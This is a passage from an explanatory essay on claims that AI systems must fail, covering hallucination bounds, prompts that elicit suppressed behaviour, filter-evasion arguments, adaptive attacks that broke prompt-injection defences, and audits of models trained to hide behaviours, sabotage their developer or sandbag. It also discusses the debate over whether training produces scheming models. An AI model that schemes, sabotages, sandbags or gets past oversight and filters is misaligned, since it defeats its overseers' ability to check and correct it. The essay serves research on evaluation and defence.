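Suppose a million posts describe lunches, half describe a lunch that no other post mentions, and each lunch has a million possible combinations of food and place. Then m is 0.5, the third term is 0.0003 and the last is 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model must state falsehoods at least 49% of the time. The third term grows somewhat if unseen statements are not all equally likely to be true.

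Unlike the isoperimetric theorems, this bound quickly leads to concrete examples of failure. If ten statements are sampled from such a model, at least one is almost certainly false, although only someone who knows what people ate can tell which.

Kalai and Vempala stress that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can avoid it by giving up calibration. A model that only repeats its training documents never states a falsehood in their setting, but it is badly calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for models to invent book titles, which usually appear many times in training data, or to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules. No one can prove a much higher lower bound on the hallucination rate in general, because they describe a nearly calibrated model whose rate is at most m.

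### Later bounds, and ways to make errors rare

The 2023 bound gives no useful guarantee for birthdays, because each person has only 364 wrong dates, which makes the third term 300/364, or 0.82. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers birthdays and allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". Suppose there are a billion training examples, and a fifth of them each give the birthday of someone whose birthday appears in no other example. The new theorem puts a calibrated model's error rate at 18.9% or more. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to 7.7% because the allowance for sampling error is larger.

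In their more general argument, they use a language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. They test this classifier on an equal mix of true statements and random errors. The model's rate of false output is then at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less a term for miscalibration. If no pattern separates true statements from false ones, both the classifier and the model must do badly.

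The same paper limits the conclusion to base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination partly on the tests that developers try to do well on. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

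In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship directly by training simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts appearing only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below that share partly because miscalibration rose too. They then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating some training examples. Repeating as few as 5% of the examples cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. In fine-tuned language models, the method significantly reduced hallucination in six of eight set-ups.

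However, miscalibration alone doesn't guarantee fewer errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept the assumption that the data can't separate unseen facts from unseen falsehoods, but didn't require the model to be calibrated. Errors then depend on how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If the rate is 10%, almost all of that 10% goes to falsehoods, whether or not the model is calibrated. Collecting more data doesn't help if the innovation rate stays the same. But the assumption fails where unseen facts follow a pattern. For example, a model that has learned addition can state new sums correctly.

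*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) still uses the original bound, concluding from it that simple counts of the training data can predict a well-calibrated model's hallucination rate.

Xu and colleagues (2024) gave a separate argument that hallucination is inevitable, though it doesn't establish a rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. The argument applies the trick of flipping the learner's labels to all models at once. Let h₁, h₂, h₃, … be all the computable models and s₁, s₂, s₃, … all the prompts, and let the correct answer to the k-th prompt be some string that none of the first k models gives. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many prompts. The fifth model, for example, is wrong on the fifth prompt and every later one.

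Infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. A model that fails on every prompt longer than a billion characters, and on no others, fails on infinitely many prompts that nobody will ever send. Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be. This answers the infinite-list argument but doesn't refute Kalai and Vempala, whose bound is on a probability and falls only as fewer facts appear just once. They note that in many collections the share of items appearing once stays constant as the collection grows.

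### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Developers train chat models to avoid unwanted behaviour, but this training usually makes it rare without removing it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that for any behaviour that still has a non-zero probability, some prompt will bring it out.

The theorem applies to a model that can be written as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. A prompt that the bad component is more likely to write than the good one shifts the weight towards the bad component, much as evidence shifts a belief under Bayes' rule. The theorem also assumes that the bad component keeps behaving badly after any prompt, and that the components stay distinguishable, so that each sentence typical of the bad one multiplies its relative weight by at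 least e^β on average. A prompt of (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)/β sentences is then enough to bring the whole model's behaviour within ε of the bad component's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Suppressing the bad component is a weak defence because the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of about one to seven sentences. If β is 10, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds less than one sentence. A fixed instruction to behave well also increases the required length, roughly in proportion to the length of the instruction.

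The theorem requires a persistent bad component, not just a non-zero probability of bad behaviour. Suppose a model makes one sentence in a thousand rude, at random, whatever the prompt. Its probability of rudeness is non-zero, but no prompt can raise it. The theorem doesn't apply because this model has no component that stays rude. The chance of n rude sentences in a row is 1 in 1,000ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed weight α.

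The proof obtains the prompt by sampling from the bad component, but nobody can extract that component from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used a separately trained model as a stand-in and found that a Llama chat model's behaviour deteriorated after a few sentences, as their theory predicts. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the behaviours they tested, but it doesn't show that every rare behaviour has a persistent component behind it.

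The theorem also assumes that developers don't intervene while the model runs. In 2024, Wolf and several of the same colleagues analysed one such intervention, which adds vectors to the model's internal activations. Under their assumptions it can guarantee good behaviour, but it makes the model less helpful. The improvement in behaviour grows in proportion to the size of the vector, while the loss of helpfulness grows with the square of that size.

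### Incompleteness and input filters

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) argues more broadly that any filter will miss some harmful prompt. He adapts Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Under that theorem, any fixed set of rules for proving mathematical statements leaves some true ones unproved.

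The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that a policy blocks. Many such statements are true, because there are infinitely many blocked prompts and only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. Suppose a reliable checker could verify a proof of one of these statements. A short program could then search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output the prompt x. Apart from a fixed part, this program contains only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that was proved to require a longer program. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker never accepts a proof of any of these statements, although many are true.

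Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the proof doesn't show this. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, not about whether x is harmful, and x comes from the prompts that the policy already blocks. The proof also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, because such a filter blocks infinitely many, yet no prompt gets past it. The proof applies to a filter that allows only ten approved questions too, and no adversarial prompt gets past that filter either.

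A weaker conclusion does follow from Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will stop. Suppose that prompts can contain any program, that the system runs it without a time limit, and that harm occurs exactly when the program finishes. Then any filter that always reaches a decision must let some harmful prompts through or block some harmless ones. A filter that blocks every prompt, for example, stops all the harmful ones but also blocks all the harmless ones.

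Vassilev also offers a version for systems that accept prompts of limited length. The fixed part of the search program includes the checker's code, so its length matters here. A prompt of a million tokens, at about four characters each, is about 32 million bits long, so a program only slightly longer can print any such prompt. If the checker is a language model with billions of parameters, its code is far longer than that. In that case, the statement about x is false for every prompt when n is large enough for the proof to work, and the checker is right not to accept it.

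Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a prompt. He sees this as a chance for defenders to search for new attacks themselves and update their filters. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

An earlier incompleteness argument does name an input. Qi and Han (2020), in *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable*, built a set of millions of logical formulas in two classes. The classes can be read as "true" and "false", or as "provable" and "not provable" in a deliberately weak system of logic. Both readings fit all the data, but they disagree about a formula called Peirce's law, which is true but unprovable in that system. Qi and Han call this formula an adversarial example because they redefine the term to mean any input on which natural readings of the data disagree. An adversarial example in this sense is a fault in the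 data, which doesn't settle the right answer, and a model may well give the answer its designers wanted.

### Choosing what to count

Turning a count of failures into a probability requires choosing a weight for each case. Suppose a model uses an alphabet of 100 characters and fails on every prompt of exactly 1,000 characters and on no others. It then fails on 99% of all possible prompts up to that length, but its users might hardly ever see a failure. Wolpert's theorem has this weakness because it weights all labellings equally. Kalai and Vempala do better because they take their weights from the text the model learns from, although they still have to assume that unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

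The same problem arose in a 2024 dispute about scheming, where a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith had set out the argument that many more goals would lead a model to scheme than to be honest, so training may well produce a schemer. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" that the same reasoning would imply that machine learning cannot work. As in the four-bit example, far more functions fit a training set and fail on new data than fit it and succeed, yet neural networks routinely succeed.

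Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that they should instead have counted the programs or network settings that produce each function, which gives simple functions more weight because more settings produce them. This kind of count can explain why networks generalise, so the fact that they do doesn't refute every counting argument. But the number of possible scheming goals is then weak evidence on its own, because the result depends on which settings training reaches.

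## The view that only an exhibited failure should count

Published impossibility arguments can contain mistakes that few readers notice. Shafahi and colleagues printed a false bound for the cube, one of Dohmatob's corollaries greatly overstates the strength of ℓ∞ attacks, and Vassilev's proof doesn't support his conclusion about filters. A reader has to work through the mathematics to find such mistakes, but can check an input offered as a failure by running the model once and looking at the output. The check is the same whether the input came from a theorem, a long computation or a lucky guess.

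Requiring actual failing inputs would have exposed Dohmatob's error quickly. In the example of a classifier whose errors depend only on the first feature, someone who tried to produce the promised inputs for 100 random members of the class would succeed for about one, not the claimed 99.

A witness also shows that the failure can be found, so an attacker might find it too, and it gives engineers a specific fault to repair. An existence proof does neither. Researchers who study adversarial examples already follow this standard. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) observe in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that anyone who claims to have broken a defence has to produce inputs that defeat it. They think the rule is a mistake, but it has settled many disputes.

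### Defences that fell to examples

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, or slope, of the network's error. Inventors of new defences reported that such attacks failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. The inventors of each had claimed, without a formal proof, that it withstood attackers with full access to the network. Seven of the nine only made the gradient useless. Some included steps with no gradient, some added randomness, and some used such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

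The errors were still there, and the team found them by approximating the gradient or averaging it over the randomness. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits on image changes that each defence's inventors had set. Under attack, the six classified between 0% and 9% of images correctly, measured without the extra adversarial training that some of their inventors recommended.

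The remaining two defences relied on adversarial training, which means training a network to classify adversarial examples correctly. One of these networks still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that contradicted its inventors' claims. The failing inputs distinguished this defence from the six that collapsed, which the geometric theorems of the same year can't do because they apply to every classifier.

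Later teams repeated the exercise with similar results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences published at leading conferences, although the inventors had tried to test them with attacks adapted to the defence. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve defences meant to stop prompts from making language models misbehave. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Many earlier tests had used fixed lists of old prompts. In a competition with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed prompts always failed.

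Checking an exhibited failure takes more care with a language model than with an image classifier that reads stop signs, because someone has to decide whether the model's reply counts as a failure. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't just fooled the automatic scoring.

Adversarial training has survived these tests, but it has serious drawbacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it works poorly for large models and doesn't protect against kinds of attack not included in the training.

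### Superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. "We know the victim must have weak spots", they wrote, because perfect play is out of reach in a game with about 10^172 possible positions. Probably nobody would dispute this non-constructive failure claim, but KataGo's users could not learn from it what a weak spot looked like or whether an opponent could exploit one.

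The team trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. They added a rule to prevent this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. A new adversary, trained against the repaired version, got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

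The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it wasn't a better player than KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. KataGo's developer, David Wu, confirmed the weakness, and other players used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions of this kind to start 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary won none of 50 games against one of the resulting networks. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, now searching more deeply. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of repair by training new adversaries against each.

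| Repair | Search steps per move by the repaired program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known weak positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, continued to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same nine rounds, another adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design (a vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. The adversary that won 81% of its games won 4% when the repaired program searched 4,096 steps per move, and most attacks took more compute to train. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. But the 91% adversary used a new trick, and all the others in the table used variations on the ring. People see little difference between these variations, but the repaired programs handled the versions they had trained on and lost to new ones.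 Engineers can therefore start from a witness, but a program that passes a test on it may still have the underlying fault.

### SHA-1, before and after a collision

SHA-1, a hash function from 1995 that is older than SHA-256, gives each message a 160-bit fingerprint. Websites used it in their certificates, the signed files that let a browser confirm a site's identity. The pigeonhole argument proved from the start that SHA-1 had collisions, but that was no reason to stop using it.

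In February 2005, three Chinese cryptographers announced a method for finding a collision in SHA-1 with about 2^69 computations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than the 2^80 that brute force takes, but they had no collision to show. Kaminsky (2005), in *SHA-1 cracked*, pointed out that nobody should expect one soon, because a team able to run 2^69 computations could have broken MD5, an older function, by brute force. At first, even experts relied partly on trust. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2005), in *SHA-1 Broken*, couldn't tell whether the attack was real, but thought that the paper looked good and that the team was reputable. Three days later, in *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*, he quoted another cryptographer's advice to "walk, but not run, to the fire exits", and told ordinary internet users not to panic but urged everyone to move to other functions.

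NIST acted first, telling US federal agencies in March 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical and requiring them to switch after 2010 (NIST, 2022). An industry group of browser makers and certificate issuers recommended a move away from SHA-1 in 2011 (Google, 2014). In November 2013, Microsoft announced that issuers must stop using it for new website certificates by January 2016, according to Entrust (2014), itself a certificate issuer. Chromium Blog's *Gradually Sunsetting SHA-1* (2014) announced that Chrome would start downgrading sites that November if their SHA-1 certificates ran past 1 January 2017. In 2015, researchers estimated that a collision would cost $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing, SecurityWeek reported.

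On 23 February 2017, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) announced the collision in *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* and released two PDF files with different contents and the same SHA-1 fingerprint. Finding them took about nine quintillion hash computations, but anyone can check them in a moment. The team hoped that the files would "finally convince the industry", and CWI and Google (2017), the two organisations behind the work, complained in a press release that the industry had been too slow. Google added protection against such files to Gmail. That May, Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code, switched by default to a version of SHA-1 that detects this attack. After researchers published more severe attacks in 2020, NIST decided to stop using SHA-1 to protect data by the end of 2030.

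Supporters of the witness standard can point to Git and Gmail, whose developers acted within months of seeing a SHA-1 collision. But NIST acted 11 years before anyone produced one, and Chrome's cut-off date passed seven weeks before. Requiring a witness would have delayed both. The pigeonhole argument had persuaded nobody, but in 2005 the experts were persuaded by a method for finding collisions, with an estimate of the computation required, which other cryptographers could examine and improve. The history of SHA-1 therefore supports acting on such a method before anyone has the computing power to run it, but not on a bare proof that a failure exists.

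### What a failed search is worth

KataGo was public for about three years before Wang and colleagues attacked it, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it. As far as the team knew, nobody had exploited its weaknesses during that time. A judge who counted only exhibited failures would have had no evidence against it until 2022. The main objection to this standard is that the absence of an exhibited failure is evidence of safety only if someone has searched in a way that would probably have found one.

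Suppose a search finds a failure with probability q if one exists, and never reports a false one because someone checks every witness. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of there being no failure is

P(nothing found, if there is no failure) ÷ P(nothing found, if there is one) = 1 ÷ (1 − q).

Multiplying the earlier odds of no failure by this ratio gives the new odds. If the search finds existing failures 90% of the time, the ratio is 10. If it finds them 5% of the time, the ratio is about 1.05, and the odds barely change.

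| Probability of a failure before the search | After a 90% search finds nothing | After a 5% search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | 48.7% |
| 90% | 47.4% | 89.5% |
| 99% | 90.8% | 98.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row describes someone who accepts an impossibility theorem and its assumptions. A failed search can't change that person's mind about whether a failure exists, but it may show that failures are hard to find. For everyone else, 45 independent failed searches, each with a 5% chance of finding a failure if one exists, are as informative as one failed search with a 90% chance. Running the same faulty program 45 times doesn't count as 45 independent searches, because it will miss the same failures each time.

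A search that finds only 5% of failures is realistic. Zimmermann and colleagues tested published attacks on networks with guaranteed failures. They kept most of a defended network but retrained its last layer so that every test image had an adversarial example within the allowed distance. One defence's original attack found these examples only 4% of the time. After the team fixed a coding error and ran the attack for longer, it found all of them. The improved attack also lowered the unmodified network's accuracy under attack from about 60% to 1% or less.

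Eleven of thirteen published evaluations fell short of the team's pass mark, which was to find 95% of the planted failures. The two that passed were also unreliable. In one, the researchers had applied a sound attack to the wrong labels, and in the other, the planted failures were so easy that random guessing found over three quarters of them. A low score on planted failures is therefore good evidence that a search is weak, but a high score is weaker evidence that the search would find real failures.

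Researchers have begun to measure searches for hidden behaviour in language models in the same way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 unwanted behaviours each and not to admit to it. An automated investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about the behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Used as q, those figures give likelihood ratios of only about 1.6 and 2.4. Even these ratios are too high, because someone would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

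With the best tool, the success rate reached 83% to 87% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was much lower on models that had learned from example conversations, especially after stronger training against confessing. An auditor of a real model doesn't know how any hidden flaw arose, so they can't tell which success rate applies.

Small tests provide even less information about q. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditor caught all three models trained to sabotage their developer, Anthropic, and cleared two harmless ones. They infer that the audit would also catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic. But a method that finds only 37% of such models would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. *Auditing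 Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which concerns models that deliberately underperform on tests, gives no detection rate because a single team examined only ten models and couldn't repeat a blind test.

Zimmermann and colleagues also object to where this view places the burden of proof. Someone who proposes a defence claims that no attack within certain limits will succeed, which is like claiming to have proved a theorem. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without disproving the theorem. Similarly, a critic who shows that a defence's tests were too weak, even without producing a failing input, hasn't shown that the defence fails but has removed its inventors' grounds for saying that it works.

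Supporters of the witness standard can reply that a developer who finds no failure should report which search was used, how much computing it took and what share of planted failures it found. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluating the Evaluators* why this is needed, since many published tests use uneven computing budgets or unverified code. Their AttackBench system compares attacks under the same conditions so that testers can choose a strong one. Athalye and colleagues suggest a simpler check, which is to let the attack change an image without limit. Every classifier can be made to fail under those conditions, so an attack that doesn't succeed every time is faulty.

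The reply is good, and it explains why the lack of a known SHA-256 collision is reassuring, because cryptanalysts have searched hard and published how far they got. But it weakens the original position, because a model that nobody has searched properly now counts as untested instead of safe. Reporting the search effort also doesn't show that the search suited the model. Tramèr and colleagues had to design new attacks for each defence, so an attack's record against older defences may greatly overstate its chance of success against a new one. For some specially constructed models, no efficient search can succeed, and q stays close to zero however large the budget.

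## The view that a failure claim should state a rate

Some researchers ask how often a model fails, which neither an existence proof nor a single failing input can show. Their claims take the form μ(F) = p, where p is the share of inputs from a stated distribution μ that fall in the failure set F. A hospital or a software company can plan around such a number, and several methods can bound or estimate it before anyone has seen a failure.

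### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from μ and the model passes on all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is ln 20, or about 3. If the rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of samples of n inputs would include at least one failure, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.1%.

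Drug regulators rely on this rule for side effects that no trial participant had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and warns that it can make an unobserved effect look more common than it is. If none of 300 patients had a reaction, for example, the rule gives an upper bound of 1 in 100, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000. People go wrong when they read this bound as an estimate of the rate.

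The bound also assumes that the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a tester notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. This matters for language models because an automated judge often decides whether a reply was harmful.

A clean test run can't support the claim that a model does fail, because the results are consistent with a failure rate of zero. Supporting that claim requires a lower bound on the rate, such as the one Kalai and Vempala derived from the Good–Turing estimate. Showing that failures are very rare also takes a great many clean tests. A model that has passed 3,000 tests could still fail a million times in a billion queries. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures in those queries is below one, a developer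 would need three billion clean tests, which is more than the number of queries in the deployment.

### From errors in noise to errors nearby

An error rate can also show how close the errors are. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) took images that a network classified correctly and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. They measured the share μ of noisy copies that the network got wrong, assuming the noise didn't change the right answer.

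If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it matters, and that component is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The noise moves the image across the boundary with probability μ if the boundary is −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the clean image, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

For a colour image of 150,528 pixel values, with σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise vector's length is about σ√n, or 39. So a network that fails on one in a hundred random changes of that length also fails on some change about 170 times smaller.

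Even if the boundary is curved, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, and the copies are farthest from errors when the boundary is flat. The inequality doesn't limit how far the clean image is from an error, because the clean image is a single point. For example, a network that errs exactly when an image has moved more than 38.96 from the clean one gets about 1% of noisy copies wrong. A typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, but the clean image is 39 from the nearest one. Another network might have a sliver of errors right beside the clean image, too thin for random noise to hit.

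Ford and colleagues therefore tested real networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate, then used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted.

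The formula predicts typical distances well, but it can be far off for an individual image. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error with that label at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, but an attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attack found an error at 0.159, while the printed prediction was 0.081. The printed error rate of 0.21% would give a prediction of 0.115, however, and 0.081 fits a rate of 2.1%.

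The team also tested the isoperimetric bound, which applies to noisy images without any assumption about the boundary. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked each one. In all five networks, the median distance to the nearest error was already close to the maximum that the error rate allows, so any large gain in robustness on such images requires fewer errors in noise. To keep the typical noisy image at a distance of more than 5 from the nearest error at σ = 0.6, a network would need an error rate below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

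Errors in noise can be measured without an attack, by drawing random samples and counting the errors. This makes the measurement a useful check on defences that merely hide the gradient, like those that Athalye and colleagues broke. Ford and colleagues tested several such defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none reduced errors in Gaussian noise.

But the check can also lead a tester who looks only at the noise results to wrongly reject a network that resists small changes. An MNIST network with adversarial training resisted such changes well but classified only 78% of images correctly in noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which cancels small changes and makes its boundary far from flat.

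### Certifying that no failure is near

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses the same fact about flat boundaries to prove that failures are absent. The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input. If f gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and p_A is above one half, then g returns A for every input within σΦ⁻¹(p_A) of x.

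1. Fix a change δ to the input. Among all classifiers that give A to at least p_A of the noisy copies of x, look for the one that gives A to the fewest noisy copies of x + δ.
2. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. It gives A to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the noisy copies of x + δ, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ.
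4. That share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.1 and p_A = 99%, the radius is 0.23, the same number as before. An error rate of 1% in noise guarantees that f has errors within 0.23 of most noisy copies, and it also guarantees that g doesn't change its answer within 0.23 of the clean image. Because f and g are different classifiers, the two results don't conflict, and the certificate for g holds even if f has an error right next to x.

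Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. If all n noisy copies get label A, then p_A is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. With α = 5%, this is the exact form of the rule of three. They used α = 0.1% and 100,000 samples, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ even if every copy gets label A. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million samples per image.

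On ImageNet, they tested 500 images and reported the following results.

| Certified ℓ2 radius | Images classified correctly, with or without a certificate | Images classified correctly and certified at that radius | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. Even so, the last row shows 12% of images safe from changes of size 3. If the images of a class were spread evenly over the cube, fewer than three in a hundred trillion could be safe from such changes, by the 2018 theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. For 12% to be safe, some ImageNet classes must be at least four trillion times denser in places than an even spread.

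### Outputs too rare to sample

Language models take text, which has no direct equivalent of pixel noise, and the failures that worry developers may be far too rare to show up in any practical test. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a simplified version of this problem. It came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does mostly theoretical research on AI safety. The study used three small language models and eight ways of generating random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. A model counted as failing if it chose one particular token, a word or piece of a word, as its next output.

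They first ran each model on 2³² (about four billion) inputs to learn the true probabilities. For each combination of model and input type, they then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. In that many runs, ordinary sampling almost never produces the target token.

Two of the four methods use *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails exactly when its input begins with a certain word, which happens once in a million inputs. If a tester makes half of the inputs begin with that word, the model fails half the time. Those inputs are now 500,000 times more common than normal, so the tester counts each failure as two millionths of a failure. The average over all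 the sampled inputs is then about one in a million, which is the true failure rate.

Nobody knows in advance which words matter, so both methods use the model's gradients to find out. One method adjusts the probability of each token separately at each position. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that raise the target's score, so it can account for combinations of tokens.

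The remaining two methods make their estimates without looking for failing inputs. *Quadratic logit decomposition* records the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The other method, the simplest of all, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

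The two kinds of importance sampling did best, with separate token adjustment ahead on the smaller models and the random walk ahead on the larger ones. Quadratic logit decomposition came next, and the bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every target. The scores overstate how well all the methods would estimate a truly unknown probability, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the raw estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers, which would not be available in that case.

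The ranking is a problem for anyone who hopes rates will replace witnesses, because importance sampling works by finding inputs on which the event happens. If it finds none, its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton describe a case where it must do badly, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the function's output as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that hash's probability. A good estimate of a rate therefore doesn't always need a witness, even though the best methods in their experiments did.

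A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found both weaknesses in practice. On the rarest targets, importance sampling over inputs often found no triggering input and returned zero. Methods that extrapolate from activations tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. The paper proposes splitting the rare event into stages and multiplying their conditional probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-billion event might consist of nine one-in-ten steps.

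Chance affects the outputs as well as the inputs, since chat models usually choose their words at random and can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a given question gets a harmful answer. The method samples answers from an unsafe version of the model, made by altering its internal activations, and reweights them to match the original. It can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have about a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound no tighter than 0.6%.

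### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked what a test on hundreds of queries shows about a deployment with many thousands. A query can be risky even if the model refuses it, so they measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability gives far more information than a pass or a fail.

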